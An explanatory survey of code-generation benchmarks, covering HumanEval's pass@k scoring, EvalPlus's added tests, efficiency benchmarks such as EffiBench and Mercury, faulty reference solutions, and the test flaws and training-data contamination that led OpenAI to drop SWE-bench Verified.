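# Code-generation benchmarks beyond HumanEval: stronger tests and efficiency measures

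## How HumanEval scores a model, and what it leaves out

A code-generation benchmark is a fixed set of programming tasks with an automatic way of judging the programs that a language model writes for them. The best known is OpenAI's HumanEval, which Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* to test Codex, a language model they had trained on public Python code from GitHub. HumanEval has 164 small tasks, and a model solves a task when a program it writes passes a handful of tests. Researchers have since built many benchmarks on this pattern. Some add tests to catch more wrong programs. Others run the correct programs on large inputs and measure their time and memory use.

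### The tasks

Each HumanEval task asks the model to write the body of a single Python function. The model receives the function's signature (its name and arguments) and its docstring, a short English description at the top of the function, generally with a few sample inputs and outputs. Each task also includes a reference solution and a set of unit tests, which the model does not see. The reference solution is a function body written by a person, and many papers call it the canonical or ground-truth solution. Each unit test calls the function on one input and compares the result with the expected one.

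HumanEval's tasks vary widely in difficulty. Chen and colleagues estimated the chance that a single attempt by the 12-billion-parameter version of Codex passes the tests on three of them. The chance was 0.9 for returning a list with every number increased by one, and 0.17 for summing the odd numbers at even positions in a list. It was 0.005 for a task that supplies a function that scrambles a string by rotating its characters in groups of three and asks for the function that unscrambles it.

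HumanEval's tasks were all written by hand because Codex had been trained on a large part of GitHub, which already holds solutions to many published problems. Copying exercises from a contest site would have risked contamination, the presence of a benchmark's tasks or solutions in a model's training data. Writing new tasks gave less protection once HumanEval was public. The benchmark also has few tests, an average of 7.7 per task according to the HumanEval paper. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the stricter benchmark EvalPlus, reports an average of 9.6, a median of 7, and at least one task with a single test.

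*Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (Austin, Odena and colleagues, 2021), from Google Research, introduced MBPP (Mostly Basic Programming Problems), a benchmark from the same summer as HumanEval that is usually reported alongside it. Crowdworkers who knew basic Python wrote its 974 tasks, each with a one-sentence description, a solution and three tests. The solutions average 6.8 lines. Unlike HumanEval, MBPP includes the three tests in the prompt, so a program could in principle pass by returning only the three expected answers. Austin and colleagues checked for this with tests the model had not seen and found that, with occasional exceptions, solutions passed those too.

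MBPP also shows how much the wording of a task matters. Some descriptions were ambiguous, and some functions took odd arguments, such as a list and its length separately. The Google team edited and verified 426 tasks by hand. On 100 tasks that exist in both versions, the same model solved 63% before the editing and 79% after, so some of the earlier failures came from faulty questions rather than a lack of programming skill.

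### Running programs instead of comparing text

When HumanEval appeared, most researchers scored generated code by comparing its text with a reference solution. A common measure was BLEU, which comes from machine translation and counts the short sequences of words that two texts share. Others were exact match and edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into the other. *A Survey on Evaluating Large Language Models in Code Generation Tasks* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2024) notes that BLEU can mark down a program for using different variable names even if it does the same thing as the reference. Comparing text can also give a high score to a wrong program. A loop that runs while i <= n differs by one character from a loop that runs while i < n, but it may read past the end of its list. CodeBLEU, a refinement of BLEU, also compares the syntax of the two programs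 and the way data flows through them. Its scores agree better with programmers' ratings than BLEU's do, but it still rewards resemblance to one solution when any task has many correct ones.

Chen and colleagues at OpenAI computed BLEU scores for all the HumanEval programs that the 12-billion-parameter Codex had written, then compared the scores of correct and incorrect programs. The two distributions overlapped heavily, and incorrect programs often scored higher than correct ones. So the team judged programs by running them instead, as human developers do with their own code.

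Model-written code may damage the machine it runs on or contact other machines over the network, so HumanEval executes every program in a sandbox, an isolated environment with its own firewall. The evaluation software, OpenAI's *human eval*, labels each program "passed", "timed out" or "failed". A sample log on its page shows it evaluating 32,800 programs, 200 for each task, in about sixteen minutes. The method is fast and objective, but it has a built-in weakness in that it shows only what a program does on the inputs someone chose.

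### The pass@k score

HumanEval scores a model by pass@k, the probability that at least one of k programs sampled from the model for a task passes all of the task's tests. It uses a probability because a language model picks its words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a correct program on one attempt and a wrong one on the next.

The obvious way to estimate it is to draw k programs and see whether any passes, but the result jumps around from one trial to the next. Chen and colleagues draw a larger number n (200 in their paper), count the c correct ones, and compute

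pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items out of a. The denominator counts all possible groups of k programs from the n samples. The numerator counts the groups that contain only wrong programs. Their ratio is the chance of drawing nothing but failures, and one minus that is the chance of at least one success.

Suppose 3 of 10 sampled programs are correct. For k = 1, the formula gives 1 − 7/10 = 0.30. For k = 5, 21 of the 252 possible groups contain only wrong programs, so pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or about 0.92. The benchmark's overall score is the average over all tasks, so each HumanEval task is worth about 0.6 percentage points.

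Chen and colleagues show that estimating pass@5 directly from the success rate of 0.3, as 1 − (1 − 0.3)⁵ = 0.83, is biased. Suppose a model's programs are correct half the time, so that its true pass@2 is 0.75, and we estimate pass@2 from two samples. Both samples are wrong a quarter of the time, exactly one is correct half the time, and both are correct a quarter of the time. The direct calculation gives 0, 0.75 and 1 in these cases, for a weighted average of 0.625. The formula above gives 0, 1 and 1, for a weighted average of 0.75, the true value. The formula needs at least k samples, and OpenAI's software does not report pass@k when there are fewer.

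The meaning of a pass@k score depends on k. Codex solved 28.8% of HumanEval tasks with one attempt per task and 70.2% with a hundred. The higher figure assumes that somebody can pick out a correct program among the hundred, which in practice requires having the tests. A further-trained version of Codex solved 37.7% of the tasks with one attempt and 77.5% when the tests were used to choose among a hundred attempts. It solved 44.5% when the program with the highest average probability under the model was chosen instead. Pass@1, which most comparisons of models use, is closest to the experience of someone who accepts a coding assistant's first suggestion.

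The Codex figures are out of date. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026), a review of 628 studies, describes HumanEval and MBPP as saturated, meaning the best models score so near the maximum that the benchmarks no longer distinguish between them.

### What a pass leaves out

A program can pass HumanEval and still be wrong. Liu and colleagues give an example from task 58, which requires a function to return the elements two lists share, in sorted order. ChatGPT's function finds and sorts the common elements, but then converts the result to a set, a Python structure that does not preserve order. The numbers happen to come out sorted on HumanEval's own inputs, so the benchmark counts the program as correct. They come out unsorted when both lists are 6, 8, 1. EvalPlus catches many of these errors by raising the average number of tests per task to 764.

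The other defect is inefficiency, where a correct program uses far more time or memory than it needs. Huang, Qing and colleagues (2024), in *EffiBench*, asked two assistants for a program that merges two sorted lists into one. GitHub Copilot's program joined the lists end to end and then ran a bubble sort, which repeatedly compares neighbouring elements and swaps those in the wrong order. GPT-4's program went through both lists once, taking the smaller front element each time. Both programs return the right answer. For two lists of four elements, the bubble sort makes 28 comparisons and the single pass at most 7, a difference no user would notice. For two lists of 100,000 elements, the counts are about 20 billion and fewer than 200,000.

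O-notation is the usual way to describe how the work grows with the size of the input, ignoring constant factors. For lists of length n and m, the bubble sort takes O((n+m)²) time, so doubling both lengths roughly quadruples the work, while the single pass takes O(n+m) time, so its work roughly doubles.

HumanEval's inputs are too small to distinguish efficient programs from inefficient ones. Its task 55 is to compute the n-th Fibonacci number, in a sequence where each number is the sum of the previous two. *Mercury* (Du, Luu and colleagues, 2024) reports that the tests stop at the 12th number. A naive program that calls itself twice for every number needs only a few hundred calls to reach it, so it finishes almost instantly. For the 50th number, the same program needs about 40 billion calls, while a simple loop takes 50 steps. Very short runs are also hard to time, according to *Evaluating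 Language Models for Efficient Code Generation* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2024), because background activity on the machine can outweigh the program's own running time. On 100 heavier test cases for sorting a list in *Mercury*, two model-written programs both gave correct answers, but one took 121 milliseconds and the other 5,714.

Weak tests can also make efficiency scores misleading. *How Efficient is LLM-Generated Code?* (Qiu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) mentions the Fermat test for prime numbers, which is fast but gives the wrong answer for certain numbers. If a benchmark's tests omit those numbers, a program that uses the Fermat test would count as an excellent solution. Measuring speed therefore makes sense only after a strict check of correctness.

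### The benchmarks

Four benchmarks from 2024 measure the efficiency of function-sized Python programs. EffiBench compares a program's run time and memory use with those of a fast human solution to the same problem from LeetCode, a website of programming exercises. Mercury scores a program's run time relative to those of a collection of human solutions. ENAMEL, by Qiu and colleagues, compares programs with an expert's solutions. EvalPerf, from a 2024 paper by Liu, Xie and colleagues, counts the machine instructions a program executes, which is a much steadier measure than run time. That paper lists 121 tasks, but *SelfCodeAlign* (2024), which used EvalPerf to rank code models, lists 118. *COFFE* (2025) also counts instructions, for both single functions and whole files.

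Later benchmarks cover more languages and more kinds of resource use. *EffiBench-X* (Qing, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) covers six languages. *BEST* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) emphasizes memory, and its data files on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, include C++ and Python versions. *PerfArena* (Rua, Mersha and colleagues, 2026) measures energy as well as run time and peak memory, which is the most memory a program uses at any point in its run.

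In another group of benchmarks, the model has to make existing software faster. Each task in *GSO* (2025) has a snapshot of a codebase, performance tests and a human developer's change that sets the target. *SWE-Perf* (2025) and *SWE-fficiency* (2025) also use real repositories. *PerfCodeBench* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026) pairs a slow program with an expert's faster one in each task, and includes CUDA code for graphics processors. The task count for EffiBench-X below comes from the *PerfCodeBench* paper.

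| Benchmark | Year | Tasks | Languages | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 2021 | 164 | Python | Correctness |
| MBPP | 2021 | 974 | Python | Correctness |
| EvalPlus | 2023 | 164 in HumanEval+, 399 in MBPP+ | Python | Correctness, with many more tests |
| EffiBench | 2024 | 1,000 | Python | Run time and memory against a human solution |
| Mercury | 2024 | 256 (1,889 with training tasks) | Python | Run time relative to a range of human solutions |
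| ENAMEL | 2024 | 142 | Python | Run time against an expert's solution |
| EvalPerf | 2024 | 121 | Python | Instruction count against other models' solutions |
| COFFE | 2025 | 398 functions, 358 files | Python | Correctness and instruction count |
| EffiBench-X | 2025 | 623 | Python, C++, Java, JavaScript, Ruby, Go | Run time and memory against a human solution |
| BEST | 2026 | 440, each in subtasks | C++, Python | Run time and memory |
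| PerfArena | 2026 | 99 LeetCode problems, 10 compute-heavy programs | C++, C#, Java, JavaScript, PHP, Python, TypeScript | Correctness, run time, peak memory, energy |
| GSO | 2025 | Snapshots of real codebases | Those of the projects | Speed-up against a human developer's change |
| SWE-Perf | 2025 | Real repositories | Those of the projects | Speed-up against an expert's change |
| SWE-fficiency | 2025 | Real repositories | Those of the projects | Speed-up on real workloads |
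| PerfCodeBench | 2026 | 1,854 | C, C++, Go, Java, Python, CUDA | Run time against a slow baseline and an expert's solution |

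## Adding tests until wrong programs fail: EvalPlus

EvalPlus is a method and software package for automatically adding tests to an existing benchmark. Liu and colleagues first applied it to HumanEval, producing HumanEval+, which has the same tasks and about 80 times as many tests. EvalPlus uses ChatGPT to generate test inputs, makes random changes to those inputs to produce more, and runs the reference solution to get the correct outputs.

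### Generating the inputs

Random inputs are of little use for HumanEval, because each task accepts only certain inputs and a Python function rarely specifies which. One task may need a positive whole number and another a palindrome, which random letters almost never form.

Liu and colleagues therefore have ChatGPT write the first inputs. Each prompt contains the task's reference solution, a few of HumanEval's own inputs and an instruction to write more in the same format. One version of the instruction asks for corner cases (inputs at the edge of what the function accepts, such as an empty list), another for difficult inputs and a third for complex ones. The three prompts yield about 30 inputs per task, called seed inputs. The reference solution shows ChatGPT the required input format and what the function does with the input, so ChatGPT can write a valid palindrome where a random generator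 would fail.

ChatGPT was too slow and expensive to write thousands of inputs this way, so a much simpler program generates the rest by mutation, making small automatic changes to existing inputs to get new ones. The program keeps a pool that starts with HumanEval's own inputs and ChatGPT's seeds. It picks an input from the pool at random, changes it, and adds the new version to the pool if the task's function accepts it. Later changes can then build on earlier ones. Liu and colleagues set the program to produce 1,000 more inputs for each task, with a time limit of one hour.

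The mutation is "type-aware", which means that the kind of change depends on the kind of data:

| Kind of value | Possible changes |
|---|---|
| Whole or decimal number | Add 1 or subtract 1 |
| True or false | Pick one of the two at random |
| String (text) | Remove a piece, repeat a piece, or replace a piece with a mutated version of it |
| List | Remove or repeat an item, or insert or replace an item using a mutated version of one |
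| Tuple or set | As for a list |
| Dictionary | Remove an entry, change its value, or insert a mutated copy of it |

The rules apply at every level of a nested value. To change a list of strings, for example, the program may drop two letters from one of the strings. It also reuses fragments of data that have already appeared, which makes it less likely to break some hidden pattern in the inputs.

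These rules keep new inputs close to the seeds. Getting from 5 to 100,000 by adding 1 takes nearly 100,000 steps, and a list grows by about one item at a time. Mutation is therefore good at finding odd combinations of small values but poor at finding very large inputs. The same group later built EvalPerf to find inputs that expose slow programs.

A mutated input may also be invalid. If a function expects a positive whole number, subtracting 1 from an input of 1 gives 0, and the task description doesn't specify what should happen then. The reference solution might return 1 while the model's program raises an error, but that difference wouldn't show which program is correct. EvalPlus screens out such inputs with contracts, which are checks in code that define the inputs a function must accept, for example `assert n > 0`. Liu and colleagues wrote contracts by hand for 83 of the 164 tasks. A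 contract can also be added to the prompt, alongside the English description, to specify which inputs the model's program needs to handle.

The number of tests still varies between tasks. The median is 982.5 and the maximum is 1,100, but one task has only 12, presumably because its function accepts few distinct inputs.

### Judging a program by the reference solution

EvalPlus uses differential testing to decide whether a program is correct. It runs the program and the reference solution on the same input and compares the outputs. Nobody has to work out 764 correct answers by hand, but this only works if the reference solution is correct. Some of HumanEval's reference solutions were wrong, so Liu and colleagues rewrote and tested all 164 before using them.

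By default, a program's output must exactly match the reference solution's. Decimal numbers may differ by up to 0.000001 unless HumanEval sets its own tolerance. A program must also finish within a time limit. The original HumanEval allows three seconds for all of a task's tests together, which makes little sense with hundreds of tests, so EvalPlus sets a limit for each test instead. In the 2023 paper, that limit is 0.2 seconds or four times the reference solution's run time, whichever is longer.

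The minimum time limit has risen since the first version. Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of evalplus*, a copy of the project's release notes, records an early increase from 0.05 to 0.2 seconds, made so that correct programs would not fail on slow computers, and a later one to 0.5. EvalPlus's project page gives a default of one second. The limit therefore catches only extreme slowness. If a reference solution takes ten microseconds on some input, a program 50,000 times slower still passes under a one-second limit. Some programs do fail for being too slow. Liu and colleagues' conference slides list the Fibonacci-type tasks among those where pass rates fell, because many models wrote the naive recursion.

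### Why HumanEval missed the error in task 58

ChatGPT's function for task 58 finds the common elements of two lists, but its last step converts them to a set, which can lose their sorted order. Liu and colleagues show three of HumanEval's inputs for the task, and the function returns the right order on all of them. The first input has no common elements, the second has 2 and 3, and the third has 2, 3 and 4.

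This happens because of how Python stores small sets. josh.r (2019), a commenter on Python's issue tracker, explains that when a set is small, the standard version of Python puts each small whole number in the slot numbered by its remainder after division by 8. Python then reads the set back in slot order. The numbers 2, 3 and 4 go into slots 2, 3 and 4, so they come back sorted. In the EvalPlus input, where both lists are 6, 8, 1, the number 8 goes into slot 0, 1 into slot 1 and 6 into slot 6, so the function returns 8, 1, 6.

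Any small set of numbers from 0 to 7 will look sorted, so a person writing a few simple tests can easily miss the error. Small mutations of existing inputs can expose it. One of HumanEval's inputs has 5, 3, 2, 8 as its first list and 3, 2 as its second. Inserting an 8 into the second list makes the common elements 2, 3 and 8, which ChatGPT's function would return as 8, 2, 3.

The function also contains no branches, the points where a program chooses between two paths, so a single input runs every line. A tester who stopped once every line had run would write only one test, even if it missed the error. The slot order is specific to one version of Python, and josh.r warns that other versions may order the same numbers differently. The function is wrong in every version because Python does not guarantee the order of a set, but whether a given test shows the error can depend on the version.

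### Reducing the test suite

Testing 200 programs for each of 164 tasks on the full suite takes up to 25 million test runs. Liu and colleagues therefore built a smaller version, HumanEval+ Mini, which averages 16.1 tests per task and is meant to leave out only redundant tests.

To shrink its test suite, EvalPlus lists the things that the full suite achieves and looks for a small group of tests that achieves all of them. This is a set-covering problem, and a simple way to solve it approximately is to keep choosing the test that achieves the most of what remains. Suppose the list has six items, and test A achieves items 1 to 4, test B items 1, 2 and 5, test C items 3, 4 and 6, and test D items 5 and 6. The method picks A, then D, and stops. This "greedy" method is fast, but it does not always find the smallest group.

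Liu and colleagues tried three kinds of items for the list. The first was branch coverage, the set of branches that the tests cause a program to run. The second was killed mutants. To make a mutant, the researchers change the reference solution rather than an input, adding a deliberate bug with one small edit such as replacing < with ≤. A test "kills" the mutant if it exposes the bug. The third was killed samples, which are wrong programs written by models that a test catches. To evaluate the reduced suite fairly on a model, they left out that model's own programs when choosing the tests.

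GPT-4's results differed greatly across the three kinds. The figures below are the percentages of tasks solved with one attempt. The test counts include HumanEval's original tests.

| Test suite | Average tests per task | GPT-4's score |
|---|---|---|
| Original HumanEval | 9.6 | 88.4 |
| Reduced, keeping branch coverage | 11.3 | 86.0 |
| Reduced, keeping killed mutants | 11.4 | 82.9 |
| Reduced, keeping killed samples | 13.8 | 78.7 |
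| Reduced, keeping all three | 16.1 | 78.0 |
| Full HumanEval+ | 764.1 | 76.2 |

Branch coverage is a weak guide to which tests matter. Fewer than two extra tests per task are enough to preserve the full suite's branch coverage, but they find only a fifth of the failures that the full suite finds for GPT-4. Choosing tests that catch other models' wrong programs works much better, because models often make the same mistakes.

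The reduced suite misses GPT-4's errors on three tasks where the full suite catches them, and ChatGPT's on about as many. For several weaker models, such as StarCoder, the two suites give the same score. This is probably because the weaker models make common errors, which had already appeared in other models' programs. If so, the reduced suite may miss more of the errors of newer and stronger models, since its tests were chosen using programs from 2023 models.

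HumanEval+ Mini also saves less time than its size suggests. According to the project page, it has 47 times fewer tests than the full suite and runs at least 23% faster. The software normally stops testing a program at its first failure, so wrong programs rarely go through the whole suite. With 64 parallel processes, testing even 200 programs per task on the full suite takes only two to ten minutes.

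### What the extra tests changed in 2023

Liu and colleagues tested 26 models on both benchmarks, using greedy decoding and random sampling. In greedy decoding, the model always picks the most probable next piece of text, which gives one fixed program per task. In random sampling, it picks partly by chance, to a degree set by a parameter called temperature. For most models, the team drew 200 programs per task at each of four temperatures and reported the best result. To save time and money, they tested GPT-4 with greedy decoding only and sampled from ChatGPT at a single temperature.

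The scores below are pass@1, in percent, from the paper's table of results.

| Model | Greedy, HumanEval | Greedy, HumanEval+ | Fall in points | Sampled, HumanEval | Sampled, HumanEval+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 88.4 | 76.2 | 12.2 | – | – |
| Phind-CodeLlama (34B) | 71.3 | 67.1 | 4.2 | 71.6 | 67.0 |
| WizardCoder-CodeLlama (34B) | 73.2 | 64.6 | 8.6 | 61.6 | 54.5 |
| ChatGPT | 73.2 | 63.4 | 9.8 | 69.4 | 62.5 |
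| CodeLlama (34B) | 51.8 | 42.7 | 9.1 | 52.0 | 43.1 |
| StarCoder (15B) | 34.1 | 29.3 | 4.8 | 32.2 | 27.8 |

GPT-4 solved 145 tasks under HumanEval's tests but 125 under those of HumanEval+. About one in seven of the GPT-4 programs that HumanEval accepted was wrong or too slow. The errors were spread across the benchmark, with pass rates falling on 156 of the 164 tasks, according to the team's slides.

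The falls in pass rate of "up-to 19.3-28.9%" in the paper's abstract are relative changes, not percentage points, so they can make a small change look large. InCoder-6.7B, an early model, has the biggest relative fall under greedy decoding, 23.1%, but its score went from 15.9 to 12.2, a loss of six tasks. Some percentages in the text also disagree with the table. The text gives GPT-4's fall as 13.1%, but the table's scores give 13.8%. The smaller figure matches the HumanEval+ score of 76.8 in the project page's sample output, where GPT-4 passes one more task than in the table.

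In the study's best-known result, WizardCoder-CodeLlama and Phind-CodeLlama did no better than ChatGPT on HumanEval but beat it on HumanEval+. Both are versions of Meta's openly available CodeLlama model that other developers had trained further. Liu and colleagues conclude that a benchmark with too few tests can rank models in the wrong order.

The evidence that the new tests change the ranking of models is weaker than it looks. WizardCoder-CodeLlama leads ChatGPT by 106 tasks to 104, and two tasks out of 164 could easily go the other way with a slightly different prompt. With random sampling, Phind-CodeLlama is ahead of ChatGPT on both benchmarks and WizardCoder-CodeLlama is well behind on both, so the ranking does not change. ChatGPT might have done better if the team had tried several temperatures, as it did for the other two models. Phind-CodeLlama's result is more convincing, because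 it failed the new tests on only seven tasks it had previously passed, compared with sixteen for ChatGPT. Other reversals in the paper, such as SantaCoder passing InCoder-6.7B, rest on a difference of a single task.

The EvalPlus study's comparison of models is now out of date. *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code* (July 2026) tested five newer models, including GPT-5.3-codex and Gemini 3.5 Flash, on 24 HumanEval+ tasks and reports that 3–12% of first attempts failed. Most of the failures were ordinary logic errors, such as a loop that stops one number too early, which almost any reasonable test would catch.

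### MBPP+ and later versions

The EvalPlus team next extended MBPP, starting with the hand-checked part, which has 427 tasks by the team's count. They removed badly formed tasks, leaving 399, and corrected incorrect reference solutions. The average number of tests per task rose from 3.1 to 108.5.

In April 2024 the EvalPlus team removed another 21 tasks from MBPP+, mostly because the tests inherited from MBPP were wrong, leaving 378. The team told users to expect scores about 4 points higher as a result. For example, a model that had solved 280 of the previous 399 tasks, and none of the 21 removed, would rise from 70.2% to 74.1% without solving any more tasks. That increase is larger than many of the gaps between models in the table above, so comparisons of MBPP+ scores need to include the dataset version.

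Extra tests do not remove MBPP's other weaknesses. A sample MBPP+ task in the documentation of the evaluation tool EvalScope asks for the elements that two lists share and shows the model several tests. The tests convert the function's answer to a set before comparing it, so, unlike in task 58, order is irrelevant. The one-sentence description does not mention order, so the model has to infer from the tests that it does not matter. Uniyal, Singh and colleagues, in *One-to-many testing for code generation from (just) natural language*, criticize MBPP for relying on such visible tests to show the model what kind of function to write. They also find that the exact wording of its tasks appears in training data and that its descriptions and tests often match poorly. Their version, MBUPP, rewrites the descriptions and accepts a program that passes any one of several sets of tests, to allow for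 more than one reasonable reading of a task.

The release notes list corrections to the contracts, inputs, prompts and reference solutions of about twenty HumanEval+ tasks, some of which were fixed more than once. The first study covered 14 models, and the public leaderboard included 82 by early 2024. The leaderboard ranks models by pass@1 with greedy decoding, using version 0.1.10 of HumanEval+ and version 0.2.0 of MBPP+. The latest software release, from October 2024, also includes EvalPerf.

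Researchers still use both datasets. *Improving LLM Code Generation via Requirement-Aware Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests a new training method on HumanEval+ and the 378-task MBPP+, as well as on the original benchmarks.

### What more tests cannot settle

EvalPlus tests HumanEval's tasks more strictly but adds no new tasks. HumanEval+ still consists of 164 short functions, so a high score is weak evidence that a model can work on a large program. The extra tests also don't protect against contamination, because a model that has memorised a task's reference solution will pass any number of tests on it. According to its notes, the EvalPlus leaderboard relies on model developers to keep the tasks out of their training data, and it marks the models whose training data is public so that others can check.

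More tests of the same kind also bring smaller and smaller gains. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation*, studied methods in which a generator produces the inputs and a reference solution supplies the answers, a family in which they include EvalPlus. They argue that such tests tend to resemble each other, so that a program which survives one will probably survive the next. A suite of n tests is then worth only about

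n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones, where ρ is the average correlation between the results of two tests. If a single test exposes a given wrong program with probability p, the chance that the whole suite exposes it levels off at about 1 − (1 − p)^(1/ρ), however many tests one adds.

Suppose that p is 0.1 and ρ is 0.05. Ten tests then catch the wrong program about 52% of the time, 100 tests 83%, and 764 tests 87%. Adding more tests of the same kind can't raise the rate above 88%. The last several hundred tests add very little, and a different kind of input would help more.

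Ma and colleagues found this levelling-off in an experiment with 1,840 programming contest problems, each with an average of about 37 wrong programs that people had submitted. On AtCoder, one of the three contest sites, fifty random inputs per problem exposed every known wrong program for only 23% of the problems. This figure does not carry over to HumanEval+, because contest problems are harder than HumanEval's and the inputs were sampled randomly rather than generated with EvalPlus's seeds and mutations. The team also found that tests built by language models miss many errors typical of human programmers. That matters less for a benchmark that judges only programs written by models, whose errors the team found to be much more alike.

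Another limitation is that EvalPlus chooses its inputs in advance, so it cannot look for an input that breaks a particular program, as a careful human reviewer would. *Disproving Program Equivalence with LLMs* (Allamanis and Yin, 2025) introduces ProbeGen, a system that does this with a language model. ProbeGen shows the model both the program and the reference solution, asks it for inputs on which the two might differ, runs them, and returns the outputs so that the model can try again. Among programs that had passed the tests of LBPP, a newer Python benchmark, ProbeGen found a difference from the reference solution in 24%, or about 18% after a correction for differences that did not matter.

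LBPP lacks the kind of extra tests that EvalPlus adds to HumanEval, so ProbeGen would probably find fewer wrong programs among those that pass HumanEval+. ProbeGen also takes much more compute than running a fixed set of tests, because it calls a language model for each program. Allamanis and Yin suggest using it only on programs that have already passed the fixed tests. Like EvalPlus, it can find errors in a program but can't prove the program correct.

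Only a mathematical proof covers every possible input. Liu and colleagues leave such proofs to future work and mention Dafny, a programming language with a built-in checker that can prove that a program meets a formal specification. *Verified but Vacuous* (2026) distinguishes whether the checker accepts a program from whether the specification captures what the task asked for, since the first can be true without the second.

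The reference solution raises a similar problem for EvalPlus, because any difference from it counts as an error. Allamanis and Yin describe two programs that count how often a string occurs in a text, ignoring case. They disagree on some Greek text because one converts the whole text to lower case at once and the other goes letter by letter, and the Greek letter sigma has a special lower-case form at the end of a word. The difference wouldn't matter in a student exercise but could be a real bug in software for Greek users. With a fixed reference solution, whichever program matches it counts as correct and the other as wrong.

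Some tasks have several correct answers, so requiring an exact match with one reference solution's output fails programs that return a different correct answer. For example, HumanEval's task 32 asks for a zero of a polynomial, which can have more than one. The EvalPlus team removed extreme inputs from the task, then changed its contract, and then changed how it judges answers to the task. *Scaffold, Not Vocabulary* (2026) still left the task out of one of its two experiments.

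## Checking that the tests themselves are right

A benchmark's tests can pass a wrong program, as HumanEval's tests did with ChatGPT's answer to task 58, or fail a correct one. Adding tests catches more wrong programs, but any new test may also check for behavior the task didn't specify, which makes correct programs fail.

To find wrong programs that pass the tests, an evaluator searches for inputs that break passing programs. To find correct programs that fail, the evaluator reads the tests for tasks that strong models keep failing, or solves a task in an unusual but valid way and checks whether the solution passes.

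### Errors in the reference solutions

EvalPlus takes its expected outputs from the reference solution, so a mistake there makes correct programs fail and lets programs with the same mistake pass. Liu and colleagues found 18 defects in HumanEval's reference solutions, affecting about 11% of its tasks. Ten had wrong logic, five mishandled edge cases such as an empty list, and three were slow even on inputs of reasonable size. The team found them by rewriting every solution and comparing the old and new versions with differential testing.

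Task 124 asks for a function that checks whether a date is valid. The reference solution is meant to reject a date in a 30-day month if the day is below 1 or above 30. Its condition is:

`month in [4, 6, 9, 11] and day < 1 or day > 30`

Python applies "and" before "or", so it groups the condition like this:

`(month in [4, 6, 9, 11] and day < 1) or day > 30`

The part after "or" no longer depends on the month. For 12-31-1999, the month is not in the list, but 31 is greater than 30, so the function rejects the date, as it does the 31st of every month. Putting brackets around `day < 1 or day > 30` fixes it. None of HumanEval's own tests caught the mistake. If EvalPlus had kept this reference solution and added a test for 31 December, it would have failed every model that handled that date correctly.

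Comparing two solutions reveals only the mistakes they don't share, and only on the inputs someone tries. For ENAMEL, Qiu and colleagues had an expert write new solutions and tests for 142 of the HumanEval tasks. The tests found errors in 11 of HumanEval's reference solutions and in 4 of HumanEval+'s, which Liu's team had already rewritten and tested. Liu's team had counted 15 incorrect solutions in HumanEval, and ENAMEL may have found fewer because it leaves out 22 tasks. A separate check on large inputs found that 34 of HumanEval's solutions and 27 of HumanEval+'s were too slow for ENAMEL's time limit.

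### Vague descriptions

When two solutions disagree, someone has to decide which is right from the task description, which may be ambiguous. A program can then follow a reasonable reading of the task and still fail the tests. Liu and colleagues warn that ambiguous descriptions make capable models look incapable. Contracts and rewritten descriptions help only if someone notices the ambiguity, which is hard for a person who already knows the intended answer.

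### Tests that reject correct fixes

The problem is worse in benchmarks built from whole software projects, because nobody wrote their tests for a benchmark. The best known is SWE-bench, released in 2023. Each task gives the model an issue (a bug report or request) from one of 12 open-source Python projects, along with the project's code at the time. The model writes a patch, a set of changes to the code. The tests come from the pull request, the proposed change that a human developer wrote to resolve the issue. Some fail on the old code and must pass after the fix, and others must keep passing. The developer's patch serves as the reference solution.

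In 2024, OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 SWE-bench tasks, three to a task, and published 500 that they judged sound as SWE-bench Verified. It became a standard measure of coding ability. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

OpenAI's best-known reason is an audit of 138 tasks that its model o3 did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one, and a further team checked every problem they raised. The audit found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks:

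| Flaw | Share of the 138 tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow tests, which require one particular implementation | 35.5% | A task for the code checker pylint has tests that import a function called `get_annotation`, a name the description never mentions |
| Wide tests, which check behaviour the description does not ask for | 18.8% | A pull request for the mathematics library SymPy fixed three issues, and the task describes only one |
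| Other flaws | 5.1% | – |

The 59.4% applies only to tasks chosen because a strong model struggled with them. It amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. A model that failed only those tasks would score about 84%, and the best published score was then 80.9%, which left little room for real improvement.

GPT-5.2, one of OpenAI's own models, solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. On a task from the web framework Django, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only` that the description does not clearly ask for. The model wrote in its reasoning that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1, so it was probably relying on something in its training data.

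To look for more contamination, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models about each task over as many as 15 turns. All three could reproduce parts of some tasks or their solutions. Google's Gemini 3 Flash wrote out one task's description and patch when given only the task's identifier. GPT-5 had been given the solutions and could have leaked them, so a separate model checked the conversations that showed strong contamination. These examples show that the models had seen some of the tasks, but OpenAI does not say how many. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, a newer and harder benchmark where it found fewer and milder cases. The research group Epoch AI now labels the older benchmark "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*.

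### Adding tests to SWE-bench

SWE-bench's tests also accept some wrong patches. In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to decide where in a project new tests belonged and to write them. They then ran the new tests on the developer's patch and on each model-written patch that had passed the original tests. When the results differed, two of the researchers read the code and decided whether the original tests had been too weak.

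One task is to make the charting library seaborn handle missing values when it fits a curve to x and y data. The original test has missing values in both x and y. A patch from an IBM agent removed the missing values from each list separately and raised an error if the lists then had different lengths. It passed the original test but failed when only x had a missing value.

UTBoost found 26 tasks in SWE-bench Verified with inadequate tests, and 92 of the 584 patches that had passed those tests were wrong. It also found a fault in the software that reads the test results. When a log entry ran over two lines, the software could mistake a comment for a test name. Correcting this changed the recorded tests for 271 of the 500 tasks and exposed 79 wrong patches.

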